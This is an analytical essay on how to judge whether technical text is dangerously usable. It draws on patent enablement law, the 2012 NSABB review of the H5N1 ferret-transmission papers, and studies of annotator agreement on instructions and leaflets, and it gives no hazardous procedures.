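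The Court accepted that a few examples can be enough for a whole class if the inventor also discloses "some general quality" that makes its members suitable. This makes it harder to separate explanation from instruction. A sentence about why something works may contain none of the six features, yet a specialist who already has one recipe could use it to devise many others.

Amgen lost because it claimed more antibodies than its specification enabled. According to Fed Circuit Blog, Justice Gorsuch accepted that the specification did enable the 26 antibodies it identified. Applying the Court's standard unchanged to hazardous text would be a serious mistake, because a text with 26 working recipes could count as insufficient even though someone who wants to cause harm needs only one.

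### Enablement decisions since Amgen

In USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024), the office told examiners to keep using the Wands factors in every field of technology. It described three appeals decided after *Amgen*, all of which the patent owner or applicant lost:

- In *Baxalta*, the inventors disclosed 11 antibodies and a method for finding others among potentially millions.
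- In *Medytox*, the claim covered a treatment with a response rate anywhere from 50% to 100%, but a skilled reader could not have got above 62% without undue experimentation.
- In *Starrett*, the applicant claimed a system for telepathic communication in more than 140 trillion possible versions.

The appeals court reasoned similarly in December 2025 in *Seagen v. Daiichi Sankyo*, a case about a way of delivering chemotherapy. Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries December 10, 2025* (2025) quotes the court as reasoning that "the scale of trial and error is so vast and the science so unpredictable".

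Two decisions in 2026 went opposite ways. In *Teva v. Eli Lilly*, decided in April, Teva had claimed the use of a known class of antibodies to treat headaches. The trial judge ruled the patents invalid. The appeals court reversed, in part because the judge had not taken account of well-established background knowledge (Cooley, 2026). Lilly had also in effect accepted that a specialist reading the specification would understand that any antibody in the class could treat headaches, which, according to Dinsmore's *Teva v. Lilly*, left nothing to find out by experiment.

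In July, Judge Lourie (2026), in *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP*, explained why Wyeth had lost the $107.5 million a jury had awarded it over a lung cancer treatment. Wyeth had claimed a daily dose that would have a therapeutic effect in a patient. Its specification projected doses of 1 to 1,000 mg a day, preferably 2 to 500, but reported experiments only on cells in the laboratory. Wyeth's own experts agreed that for at least two of the three example drugs, the ranges went above what patients could tolerate. A doctor could not have picked a dose from this text, even though an annotator would have been right to tick "quantities" for it.

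### What a patent may leave out

The USPTO tells examiners that inventors may, and ideally should, leave out whatever specialists in the field already know. For a brand-new technology, the specification has to supply nearly everything, because even specialists know little about it from other sources. Whether a text is complete therefore depends on who is reading it, and an annotator who marks a gap is making a claim about what that reader knows.

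What readers know also changes over time. In a USPTO example, a disclosure that would not have been enabling if filed in January 1990 might be enabling if filed in January 1996. Patent law therefore judges each application as of its filing date. People who screen for hazards can't do that, because a reader today can combine an old document with newer knowledge, so a text cleared years ago may need another review even if it hasn't changed.

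The skilled reader can also be more than one person. For an invention that combined computing with fuel injection, the patent office's appeal board held that the description was sufficient if specialists in the two fields could carry out the invention together. A hazard test that assumes a lone reader may underestimate the danger of a text that two specialists could use together.

A patent's writer can leave only so much to the reader. Wyeth asserted in its specification that the skilled person "is aware of the effective dose for each patient". IPWatchdog's *CAFC Affirms Lack of Enablement Ruling Due to Gaps in Specification* (2026) quotes the court's answer that a specialist's knowledge could not be the only thing enabling the disputed parts of the claim.

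### Examples that nobody has carried out

The law does not require an example in a patent to record something the inventor did. A working example reports work that someone performed, while a prophetic example describes results that the inventor only predicts. An inventor can get a patent without having made the invention, and under the USPTO's rules, prophetic examples are not by themselves a reason to find that a specification fails.

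The main clue to whether an example was actually carried out is its verb tense. Inventors should write prophetic examples in the present or future tense and keep the past tense for work they have done, but some don't. In *Apotex v. UCB* (2014), the inventor admitted that he had never performed the experiments in his patent, though he had written the examples entirely in the past tense. Tense is even less help outside patents, because recipes and laboratory protocols are usually in the imperative whether or not anyone has tried them.

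A prophetic example can have ordered steps, named materials, exact quantities and conditions, and even advice on what to do if the product comes out wrong, so it could score six out of six even if the procedure doesn't work. An examiner who doubts an example can ask the applicant for test results, but a person labelling passages usually has no one to ask and should not test a hazardous procedure. The score therefore measures how closely the passage resembles a usable procedure, which may be good enough for a cautious filter but is weak evidence of uplift.

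### Enablement as a hazard test

If the skilled reader is a dairy technician, the enablement test barely distinguishes the five yoghurt versions. Yoghurt making is old and predictable, so the technician needs hardly any direction. The outline passes easily, and the explanation and the lone temperature probably pass too, because the writer may omit whatever the technician already knows. Enablement therefore tests actionability for a specialist, and a text can pass without giving that specialist any uplift.

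Patent law addresses something close to uplift through a separate requirement that an invention not be obvious to the same skilled reader. Helm and Murray (2026), in *Fed. Circ. In July*, point out that arguing for one requirement can weaken the case for the other. An inventor who plays down what specialists could work out for themselves, to show that the invention was not obvious, makes it harder to defend a description that lacks detail.

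Hazard judgements often concern a novice, but patent law assumes a skilled reader. If a novice replaces the technician, both recipes pass, and the explanation and the lone temperature fail. The outline is harder to judge. The novice would have to find the temperatures and the amount of starter by trial and error, one pan of milk at a time, but a few spoiled batches do not seem "undue" compared with a $50,000 study. A test that allows reasonable experimentation is more lenient than one that requires a text without gaps, and it probably better reflects what a determined reader would do.

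The procedure is much too slow for most hazard screening. Wands waited eight years from application to judgment. The *Wyeth* jury heard expert witnesses in a five-day trial, and the judge then overruled its verdict. Reversals like this don't show how often decision-makers disagree in general, because hard cases are the ones that reach appeal, but they do show that the question can be hard even with experts and plenty of time. A training-data filter has to get through millions of documents without experts or much time for each one.

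A patent examiner must accept that a specification works unless there is a reason to doubt it. Anyone adapting the test to hazard screening would also need to consider whether to keep this presumption. A screener who kept it would treat every detailed procedure as usable until somebody found a gap, which favours recall over precision.

Some of patent law's rules of evidence would transfer well to judging dual-use text. An examiner who finds a gap must say what information is missing and why a skilled reader could not supply it, and annotators could do the same in a sentence. Examiners can also challenge testimony from a witness who is more skilled than the ordinary practitioner, because that witness needs less experimentation. A biologist with a doctorate who judges what a novice could follow has the same problem. In *In re Brown* (1973), the court gave little weight to evidence from a programmer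 who had written the necessary program after several meetings with the inventor, because he might have learned things in those meetings that were not in the application. The same objection would apply to a trial in which novices follow a written protocol while a supervisor answers their questions.

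## The 2012 decision on publishing two bird flu papers

In 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, had to decide whether two scientific papers gave specialists too much information. In both, researchers reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

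Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison the other to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, had funded both projects. The board could only give advice and, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, had no legal power to stop the papers or require changes.

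### The advice of 2011

Board members began receiving the manuscripts in October 2011. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes five and a half weeks of deliberation, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. The board then advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out "methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments" by people who meant harm, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). It had never recommended such a restriction, and in 2005 it had cleared two papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

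Replication is an odd test for a hazard, because scientists write papers partly so that others can repeat the work, and any properly written paper should fail it. These two papers differed from others in the size of the possible harm, which the members called unusually high in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had weighed that harm against the benefits of full publication and unanimously agreed that the harm was greater.

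Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, told *Nature* that he had at first disliked redaction because he saw it as a slippery slope. The data and expert analysis persuaded him that the work was too easy to repeat, and he did not want to "put a recipe out there".

### Whether the danger was in the methods

The board's members wanted to limit the results as well as the experimental details. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist, Imperiale and colleagues, 2013), an editorial by six people who had served on the board, described the 2011 advice as a recommendation to remove from the papers the genetic changes that the researchers had made to the virus. Those changes are findings, so readers would still have come across them if an editor had cut only the methods section. Casadevall's word "recipe" suggests, however, that the danger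 lay in that section.

The argument for cutting results is that a specialist who already knows the methods may need to know only what worked. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including some directly involved in the research, to read the full and redacted versions under tight security. Some of the 22 observed that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, since neither team had used novel methods. Patent law lets inventors leave out what specialists already know, and for the same reason a specialist loses little when an editor cuts familiar methods from a paper. In the yoghurt example, the temperature alone could be enough for a dairy technician but not for a novice, who would not know what to do with it.

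The best argument for redacting methods anyway is that someone without laboratory training who reads that an experiment succeeded still has no procedure to follow. Redaction may also delay more capable readers somewhat. Kwok-Yung Yuen, a Hong Kong microbiologist, backed the board in *The fight over flu* (2012), a set of comments in *Nature*. He accepted that censorship would not stop a determined individual or state, but thought it would allow time to stockpile drugs and vaccines.

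A novice might not be able to use the methods section even if the journal printed it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, point out that such sections are usually brief overviews written to show that the researchers carried out an idea, not step-by-step protocols. They describe a 2010 paper on a bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, which included only two sentences on a problem that had caused two years of failed attempts. One scientist on that project worked beside the team's expert with the same reagents and tried to copy what she did, but he got 20 successful results while she got 2,000.

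Of the six features, a methods section may include named materials and conditions but will often lack troubleshooting and completeness. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye are right, cutting the section makes little difference to novices, who could not have followed it, or to specialists, who did not need it. The cut would probably most hinder trained biologists who have never worked with this kind of virus. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye's argument may apply less well to the flu papers than to the synthetic cell, because the cell's makers had to invent a technique, while the WHO participants said that the flu researchers' methods were already in wide use.

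Another problem with redaction was that public health laboratories wanted the same results that worried the board. If the laboratories knew which genetic changes mattered, they could look for those changes in viruses from birds and people. Yuen therefore proposed giving the results to the directors of laboratories in the WHO's flu network under a confidentiality agreement, even if the published papers left out the methods. The board also wanted the full details to be available to people with a legitimate need, so its advice depended on somebody setting up a system for restricted access.

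### Why nobody could arrange restricted access

Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that *Science* made its cooperation conditional on a "written, transparent plan" from the US government to give the missing information to all responsible scientists who requested it for their work. Officials began looking for a way to do this.

John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, asked in *The fight over flu* who would choose the readers and who would keep them from passing on the details. He suggested an international committee, ideally under the WHO. Approved experts would be able to view the papers only on a screen, and a database would list everyone who had seen them. He did not want national security officials to run the system, because he expected them to vet scientists by citizenship and discriminate against countries where terrorists had found refuge.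 Some of those countries were among the few with human deaths from H5N1. Fouchier and his colleague Ab Osterhaus also objected to one country dominating a decision that affected health officials everywhere.

The participants in Geneva concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers. The redacted information would have to reach scattered groups in many countries and stay secret, and the participants thought these practical problems could not be solved in the time available. They thought a system for restricted access might be worth having in future.

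There were also legal obstacles. US policy since 1985 had been that the results of fundamental research were either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that this left no room for a redacted paper unless the government invoked export controls, and that classification was impractical because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified setting. But NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board in March 2012 that export controls, together with other countries' freedom-of-information laws, made it impossible to set up selective release quickly.

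The board also heard that selective release could endanger a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu viruses and information about them. Redaction sounded like withholding information to officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers. Kenneth Berns, a geneticist on the board, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to manage selective release.

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* did redact research, publishing two papers on a newly discovered toxin without its genetic sequence because existing antidotes did not work against it. Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision, but they asked who would count as a responsible scientist and when the restriction would end, and they knew of no formal export-control review. They wrote that "a skilled person" could use the missing information to produce the toxin. In effect, the journal withheld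 a result to stop experts, which is nearly the opposite of cutting a methods section to stop novices.

The underlying problem remains unsolved. The 2026 paper *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommends that governments and publishers develop criteria for redacting methodological details and build data platforms with different levels of access.

### The reversal of March 2012

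The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, which explained the benefits of the research and the safety precautions more fully. The revisions also clarified that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some readers of the first versions had not understood. The members considered unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in nature and heard a classified security briefing. They read the manuscripts in silence for two hours, and reportedly questioned Fouchier for another two.

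NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and near-term risk" to the public, or the risk was so large that no benefit could justify it. Much of the argument was about whether the data were "immediately enabling". That test is harder to meet than the 2011 replication test, because a paper might let a competent laboratory repeat an experiment exactly and still not be immediately enabling if the result is not very dangerous or would take years to turn into a weapon. The board did not define "near-term", and its one-page statement on the same meeting used "immediate" instead.

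All 18 voting members present recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority advised against adding any information to it that would let someone make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

| Question | Majority | Six dissenters |
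|---|---|---|
| Would Fouchier's paper enable misuse soon? | No. The viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and airborne. | Yes. They appeared to be airborne and as lethal as the original strain. |
| Would the results help surveillance? | They might, by showing which genetic changes to watch for. | Perhaps eventually, but wild viruses may evolve differently, and the results could distract from more important changes. |
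| What about international cooperation? | Redaction could damage it by making the US seem to withhold health information. | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of publishing are unlikely to arrive in full soon. |

The dissenters supported publishing Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's, said nothing he heard had convinced him the altered viruses were less dangerous than the parent strain.

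The two groups had read the same manuscript but disagreed about what someone following it would produce. Neither group argued in its published reasons that the instructions were vague or missing steps. An annotator scoring the manuscript on the six features would presumably have given it the same score whichever group was right about the virus.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who also dissented, thought the meeting had been one-sided. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises a leaked letter in which he complained that the experts who addressed the board did similar research themselves and so had a stake in the outcome. Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, denied that the agenda was meant to produce any particular result. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*,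 she also said Osterholm had misunderstood the board's task, which was to judge the revised manuscripts and the new data rather than reconsider the original versions. Both journals published the papers later that year.

### The board's later checklist

In November 2012 the board published the decision tool it had used, in NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). The tool describes rare cases in which no benefit could justify publication. In these cases the research would give people enough information to threaten large populations with serious harm in the near future, and the available countermeasures would be inadequate. The tool also has three conditions that bear on how usable the text is:

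- The reader would need little or no additional information.
- The work would require only readily available materials.
- It would require little expertise or technology.

The first condition is close to the completeness test. The second is close to the test for named materials and sources, but it concerns whether a reader could get the materials, which the text may not mention. The third condition is based on a reader with little skill, so a paper that only an experienced virologist could use would not be barred automatically, though the board could still restrict it after weighing risks and benefits.

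The same document condenses these conditions into four attributes that might justify restricting a flu paper. The board did not settle whether a paper must have all four, which it called a "pivotal question". It thought that a paper with only some of them might still qualify, and that one attribute could be decisive if the possible harm was great enough. It left the decision to the judgement of whoever applied the list.

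### How much the split vote shows

The vote on Fouchier's paper is some evidence that experts can disagree about whether a text is dangerously usable. Two randomly chosen voters would have agreed only 53% of the time. The board cited the split as a sign that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

It is weak evidence, however, because it comes from one panel and two papers. A version of kappa for many raters gives about 0.15 across the two votes, which would be poor agreement, but two items are too few for a reliable kappa. Kappa is undefined for the unanimous advice of 2011. Everyone gave the same answer about both papers, so the agreement expected by chance was also 100%, and the formula divides zero by zero.

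The move from unanimity to a split doesn't show that the members were inconsistent, because the second time they had different manuscripts, new evidence and different options. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had essentially ruled out redaction, so the members had to choose between full publication and none. A member could think Fouchier's paper risky and still vote for it because suppressing it entirely seemed worse. Acting chair Paul Keim and several others at the board said afterwards they would still have preferred controlled access. Keim also said that even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

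The 18 votes were not independent, since the members had spent two days listening to the same speakers and debating with each other. They may also have had their funding in mind. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted thinking that a vote against publication might displease NIH, which funded research by many of the members. He said he ultimately followed his conscience.

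The members also had little evidence about who could repeat the work by following the papers. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who was among the dissenters, recalls in *H5N1* that much of the board's discussion was about how readily someone could repeat the work, who could do it and what facilities they would need. But Osterholm complained that the March meeting included no unbiased review of whether people without great expertise or resources could manage it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, who thought the fears about publication were exaggerated, similarly complained that in the first review the board had interviewed the lead authors but not the scientists and technicians who had done the laboratory work.

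## How far annotators agree on harmless instructions

The bird flu board voted on only two papers. Researchers who want computers to read written procedures have measured agreement on much larger samples, by first having people label hundreds of harmless procedures by hand. Their labels overlap a good deal with the six features of usable instructions, although the researchers were not looking for dangerous text. People who work on health leaflets and school feedback have also tested whether raters agree on whether a whole text is actionable.

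### Laboratory protocols

*An Annotated Corpus for Machine Reading of Instructions in Wet Lab Protocols* (Kulkarni, Xu and colleagues, 2018) covers 622 protocols from protocols.io, a website where biologists share laboratory procedures. Ten annotators marked every action and 17 types of entity, including reagents, amounts, temperatures, times and devices, then linked the marked words within each sentence using 12 types of relation. In "Heat 1 quart of milk to 185°F for 10 minutes", for example, an annotator would mark "heat", "milk" and the three measurements, then link the amount to "milk", and the temperature and time to "heat".

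Four of the ten annotators tested the guidelines over six rounds, all labelling the same ten protocols in each round. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the annotators' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.76 for entities and actions and 0.66 for relations.

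One of the four annotators was a biologist and another was a linguist. They agreed with each other on entities and actions as well as they did with the other two annotators. They agreed slightly less on relations, with an alpha of 0.61, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for the other pairings. This may be because it takes some knowledge of biology to tell which step a temperature belongs to, but not to recognize a temperature. But with only one biologist and one linguist, the gap could just as well come from differences between the two individuals.

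### Recipes for materials

In *PcMSP*, Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2022) labelled passages from 305 articles on making polycrystalline materials, which are solids, such as common metals and ceramics, made of many small crystals. Their four annotators first picked out the sentences that described making the material. Most of the remaining sentences described measurements of the finished product or the equipment. The annotators then marked and linked materials, operations and conditions, much as in the biology study.

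The researchers reported Fleiss' kappa for two rounds of work. This statistic extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators by calculating chance agreement from how often the group as a whole uses each label.

| What the annotators had to agree on | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence describes making the material | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Which words to mark, and with what label | 0.56 | 0.70 |
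| The label, once they had marked the same words | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Which two items to link, and how | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| The type of link, once they had marked the same two items | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Of these tasks, the sentence task is the closest to separating instructions from other technical writing, and annotators' agreement on it was high. But it was an easy version of the problem, because a materials expert had already chosen the paragraphs and, as Yang and colleagues point out, the two kinds of sentence look obviously different. It would probably be harder to separate a step from an explanation of why it works.

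The low figures in the table understate the agreement that matters for a hazard test. If one annotator marks "185°F" and another marks "to 185°F", the strict measure counts a disagreement, even though both noticed that the passage gives a temperature, which is all the test requires. The high figures overstate agreement because they leave out every case in which one annotator marked something that the other missed. Agreement on whether a passage contains a given feature presumably lies between the two.

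### Whether one step depends on another

The cue for ordered steps is that swapping two actions would spoil the result. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested something very similar in *Learning Action Conditions from Instructional Manuals for Instruction Understanding*, using 500 articles from WikiHow and 150 from Instructables, two websites of household and hobby instructions. Paid online workers marked "actionable" phrases, defined as those a person can follow and execute in the real world. They also marked what had to be true before each action and what the action would bring about. For instance, a cook has to slice the onions and heat the pan before putting the onions in, and stirring them should leave them caramelised.

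The average Cohen's kappa for marking phrases was 0.90 on WikiHow and 0.88 on Instructables. For linking actions to their conditions, it was only 0.57 and 0.58.

Even these figures probably overstate how much annotators agree, because software had already highlighted likely phrases, and the workers accepted its suggestions about 58% of the time. The kappa of 0.57 also comes from people selected because they tended to agree with the researchers. More than 60 took part, but only 10 passed three qualifying rounds, in which the researchers compared their answers with a set of standard ones.

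Yang and colleagues also labeled the next operation in a sequence, and their two lead annotators agreed on this label almost perfectly once they had marked the same two operations. But the label records the order in which a sentence lists the steps, and the researchers assumed that steps in successive sentences happened in the order written. People seem to agree much more easily on the order in which steps are written than on whether that order matters. For example, the onion recipe lists slicing before heating, but the cook could do either first.

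### Scoring a whole leaflet

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) asks raters for a verdict on a whole document. It has 26 items, of which 19 concern whether patients will understand the material and seven concern actionability. Its developers define actionable material as material from which people of varied backgrounds can identify what they can do. AHRQ, the US government agency behind the tool, publishes a guide to the seven items, which ask whether the material:

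- clearly identifies at least one action
- addresses the reader directly
- breaks each action into manageable, explicit steps
- provides a tool, such as a checklist, wherever one could help
- shows how to do any calculations
- explains how to use any charts or tables to take action
- uses pictures wherever they could make the instructions easier to follow.

The rater marks each applicable item "agree" or "disagree", and the score is the percentage marked "agree". A statistic about cyclists killed without helmets fails the first item, while advice to make children wear helmets on every ride passes. "Eat less salt" fails the item on explicit steps, but a limit of one teaspoon a day, with tips on how to keep to it, passes. The yoghurt explanation would fail the first item, and the outline would probably fail on explicit steps because "a little" and "warm" are too vague.

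Some of the items would not be useful in a hazard test. AHRQ marks down "Patients can find it at their drugstore" because the sentence doesn't address the reader as "you", but a criminal could use either wording. The items on tools and pictures have the same problem as completeness. A rater who can think of a helpful picture that the leaflet lacks must answer "disagree", so the answer depends partly on the rater's imagination.

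PEMAT's developers found low agreement in their first round of tests. They replaced a four-point scale with a choice of agree or disagree, and later wrote a user's guide. In the final round, two raters scored 46 leaflets and videos and gave the same answer on the actionability items 82% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.58. The most basic item, whether the material clearly identifies at least one action, had the lowest kappa of the seven, at 0.35. The developers had decided to drop items below 0.40 but kept this one because they thought it had strong theoretical support.

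Later studies report much higher agreement, though part of the difference comes from the statistic used. In *Interrater reliability of the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT)*, Vishnevetsky, Walters and Tan (2018) had two raters score each of 110 materials and found a median agreement of 0.93 on the actionability items, measured with Gwet's AC1. This statistic is designed for cases where kappa is low even though raters nearly always agree, which can happen when one answer is rare. In the developers' final round, AC1 for actionability was 0.75, while kappa for the same ratings was 0.58.

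Furukawa, Okuhara and colleagues (2022) give a more extreme example in *Translation, Cross-Cultural Adaptation, and Validation of the Japanese Version*, from their Japanese version of PEMAT. Two raters agreed 90% of the time on whether leaflets avoided distracting information, but kappa was 0.28, while AC1 was 0.88.

On the item about identifying at least one action, the Japanese raters had a kappa of 1.00 for leaflets, compared with 0.35 in the American test. That score depends on a single leaflet, which both raters marked "disagree". Their other 158 ratings were all "agree". If one rater had marked that leaflet "agree" instead, the two would still have agreed on 79 of 80 leaflets, but kappa would have dropped to about zero. The result for explicit steps is more informative because about a third of the answers were "disagree". Kappa there was 0.66, somewhat higher than the American 0.52.

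People have since used PEMAT on AI-written text. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Effectiveness for Arabic Dry Mouth Patient Education*, two raters with similar expertise agreed on 94.1% of their answers, with a kappa of 0.77. They differed only on whether the material provided a summary, an item that doesn't measure actionability.

There is some evidence that readers do better with materials that have high PEMAT scores. In the developers' test with 47 members of the public, people answered 76% of questions correctly about materials with high actionability scores and 63% about those with low scores. Furukawa and colleagues showed about 800 people either a high-scoring or a low-scoring leaflet on healthy eating, and those who saw the high-scoring one found it slightly easier to act on (6.0 out of 10, against 5.5). Neither test measured whether anyone followed the advice. PEMAT also doesn't assess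 accuracy, so a leaflet with a wrong dose could get full marks.

### A perfect score for actionability

Fawzi and colleagues found the highest agreement on actionability in tests of their AI system, which answers students' questions about coursework feedback. Two researchers independently labelled 60 answers from three AI models and agreed on actionability every time (kappa = 1.00). The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also matched them perfectly. The researchers agreed less on the other criteria, including correctness (0.84) and relevance (0.76).

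The rubric, which the annotators defined themselves, helps explain this. An answer passes if it gives the student clear steps and fails if its advice is vague or generic. Answers to purely informational questions, such as how a course is graded, pass automatically because there is no action to recommend. This makes sense for student feedback, where a factual answer to a factual question should not lose marks. But it also means the annotators don't have to judge many of the cases that would be hardest in a hazard test. Under the same rule, the yoghurt explanation would count as actionable if someone had asked why yoghurt sets.

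### What training does to agreement

In *SciEval*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) recorded how agreement between two science education researchers changed as they learned a difficult annotation scheme. The annotators scored school science lessons from 0 to 3 on 13 criteria from EQuIP, a rubric American educators use to check teaching materials against national science standards. They worked from existing expert reviews of whole teaching units and had to decide which scores and evidence applied to each lesson.

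| Stage | Lessons scored by both | Same score | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| After studying the criteria | 29 | 60.6% | 0.23 |
| After two meetings about their disagreements | the same 29 | 89.7% | 0.72 |
| During the full annotation | 24 | 95% | 0.86 |

Both annotators already knew the standards well, but that was not enough to make them agree. The first-round kappa was 0.13 for the middle school teaching unit and 0.33 for the high school one. At the meetings, a senior researcher went through the disagreements with them, and they settled on shared rules for borderline cases.

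The rise to 0.72 is weak evidence that the training worked, because the annotators were re-scoring lessons they had just discussed. The 0.86 is better evidence, because it comes from a check during the main job, when they worked independently. But it shows only that two people had learned to apply the same rules. Another pair with a different senior researcher might settle on different rules, agree just as well with each other, and disagree with the first pair.

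Training probably helps most when people disagree about what a label means. For instance, a rule that an end-point without a value is not a condition would settle how to score "until it sets" in the yoghurt outline. Some disagreements are harder to resolve. After the first round of the materials study, two of Yang and colleagues' annotators wrote extra rules for the most debatable parts, but kappa for linking items rose only from 0.49 to 0.54.

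### Which features are easy to mark

Yang and colleagues also report how well their two lead annotators agreed on each type of label. They treated one annotator's labels as correct and scored the other's with F1, a kind of average of recall and precision that reaches 100% when the two sets of labels match. F1 does not correct for chance agreement, so these figures are not comparable with kappa. The last column of the table is a judgement based on all the studies above.

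| Feature | Evidence | How easy to mark |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | F1 of 89% for amounts and similar values | Easy |
| Conditions | F1 of 94% for times and 89% for temperatures | Easy if the text gives a value |
| Named materials and sources | F1 of 87% for starting materials and 90% for brands and suppliers | Fairly easy |
| Ordered steps | F1 of 98% for the next operation; kappa of about 0.57 for links between actions and conditions | Easy to see an order, harder to tell whether it matters |
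| Troubleshooting | No direct measurement in these studies | Probably easy when the text pairs a symptom with a remedy |
| Completeness | Alpha of 0.59 for critical failures in how-to procedures, in the study by Chang and colleagues | Needs judgement |

The figure for brands and suppliers comes from only 21 examples. Agreement was lower, at 79%, on materials that do not end up in the product, such as the water used in a reaction. Yang and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have understood that label differently.

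Software did best on much the same features. A program that Kulkarni and colleagues trained on their labels reached an F1 of 94% for times and 92% for temperatures, but only 38% for descriptions of method, such as "rolling back and forth between two hands". Methods were rarer in the data, which may explain some of the gap, but they also come in far more forms than a number followed by a unit.

The easy features are therefore mostly those an annotator can find by looking at a few words. None of these figures shows that people can tell which details are decisive.

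### Why hazardous text may be harder

None of these studies asked annotators to judge harm. A person who labels a passage as hazardous has to consider what the procedure would produce, how much damage that could do, and whether the reader could easily have learned the procedure elsewhere. Two annotators could agree on all six features and still disagree about these questions. The bird flu board's split over Fouchier's paper was largely a disagreement of this kind.

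The harmless samples also contain far more instructions than a typical collection of documents. Kulkarni and colleagues used only protocols, and Wu and colleagues picked WikiHow articles with clear instructions. Wu and colleagues also used noisier material from Instructables, where workers reported at least moderate confidence about 63% of the time, compared with 83% for WikiHow. Most text in a general collection would contain no procedure, so kappa could be low despite very high raw agreement, as in the Japanese leaflet study.

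Annotators may also have different attitudes to mistakes. Wrongly labelling a leaflet on salt as actionable matters little. With hazardous text, a cautious annotator might flag anything doubtful, while another might worry about suppressing useful science, and more practice at spotting temperatures would not make them agree. A rule could tell both how cautious to be, but someone would first have to decide how many harmless documents can be wrongly flagged to catch one hazardous one.

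Calibration would also be harder to organise. Li and colleagues' annotators could discuss every disputed lesson openly and keep the examples for later. A team working on dangerous procedures would need to restrict who saw its disputed passages, and could not safely publish the most useful ones in its guidelines. Practising on yoghurt recipes would teach the team to agree about the features of a text but not about its harm.

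## Whether complete-looking instructions work in practice

An annotator who marks a text as complete is predicting that somebody could follow it to the end. Somebody has to try the procedure to find out whether the prediction is right, because annotators who agree may all have overlooked the same gap.

### Repeating experiments from the published paper

Biologists in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report that the team could not design a repeat of any of the experiments from the published paper alone. Only 17 needed few clarifications, while 137 needed some or moderate clarification and 39 needed strong or extreme clarification.

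Much of the missing information belonged to features that annotators find easy to mark. One of the better-described experiments lacked catalogue numbers for its materials, the cell density at one stage and some instrument settings. One of the worst-described also lacked the number of cells the researchers injected into mice, how they injected them and on which days they took measurements. A methods section can contain dozens of numbers and still omit one that the reader needs, so a tick for "quantities" or "conditions" is weak evidence that the section is complete.

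The team also had trouble getting materials. For 136 of the experiments, it had to ask the original authors for something that no company or public collection supplied, such as a cell line or a strain of mouse. The authors offered to share materials for 94 of these experiments, but the team did not always receive them. In one case, the legal agreement for sending a piece of DNA was still unfinished after more than a year, and the team remade the DNA itself.

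The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of experiments, and for 32% they gave no useful help or did not reply. One author answered a request for details by saying that "a standard procedure was used". The authors' helpfulness was only weakly related to the amount of clarification needed (correlation −0.20).

The figure of zero out of 193 probably makes the papers look less usable than they were. To test the original results fairly, the team had to match details that someone who only wanted the end product could change. For example, one paper gave no detailed protocol for producing tumours in mice, so the replicating laboratory used its own standard approach. A specialist with a different aim could have filled gaps the same way in many of the other experiments without contacting anyone.

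The next stage of the project is more informative about completeness. The team wrote full protocols for 87 experiments, using whatever the original authors had supplied, and outside experts reviewed the protocols before the work began. Even so, 51 of the 76 experiments that laboratories started needed changes to the protocol, and the laboratories were able to make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. They eventually completed 50 experiments.

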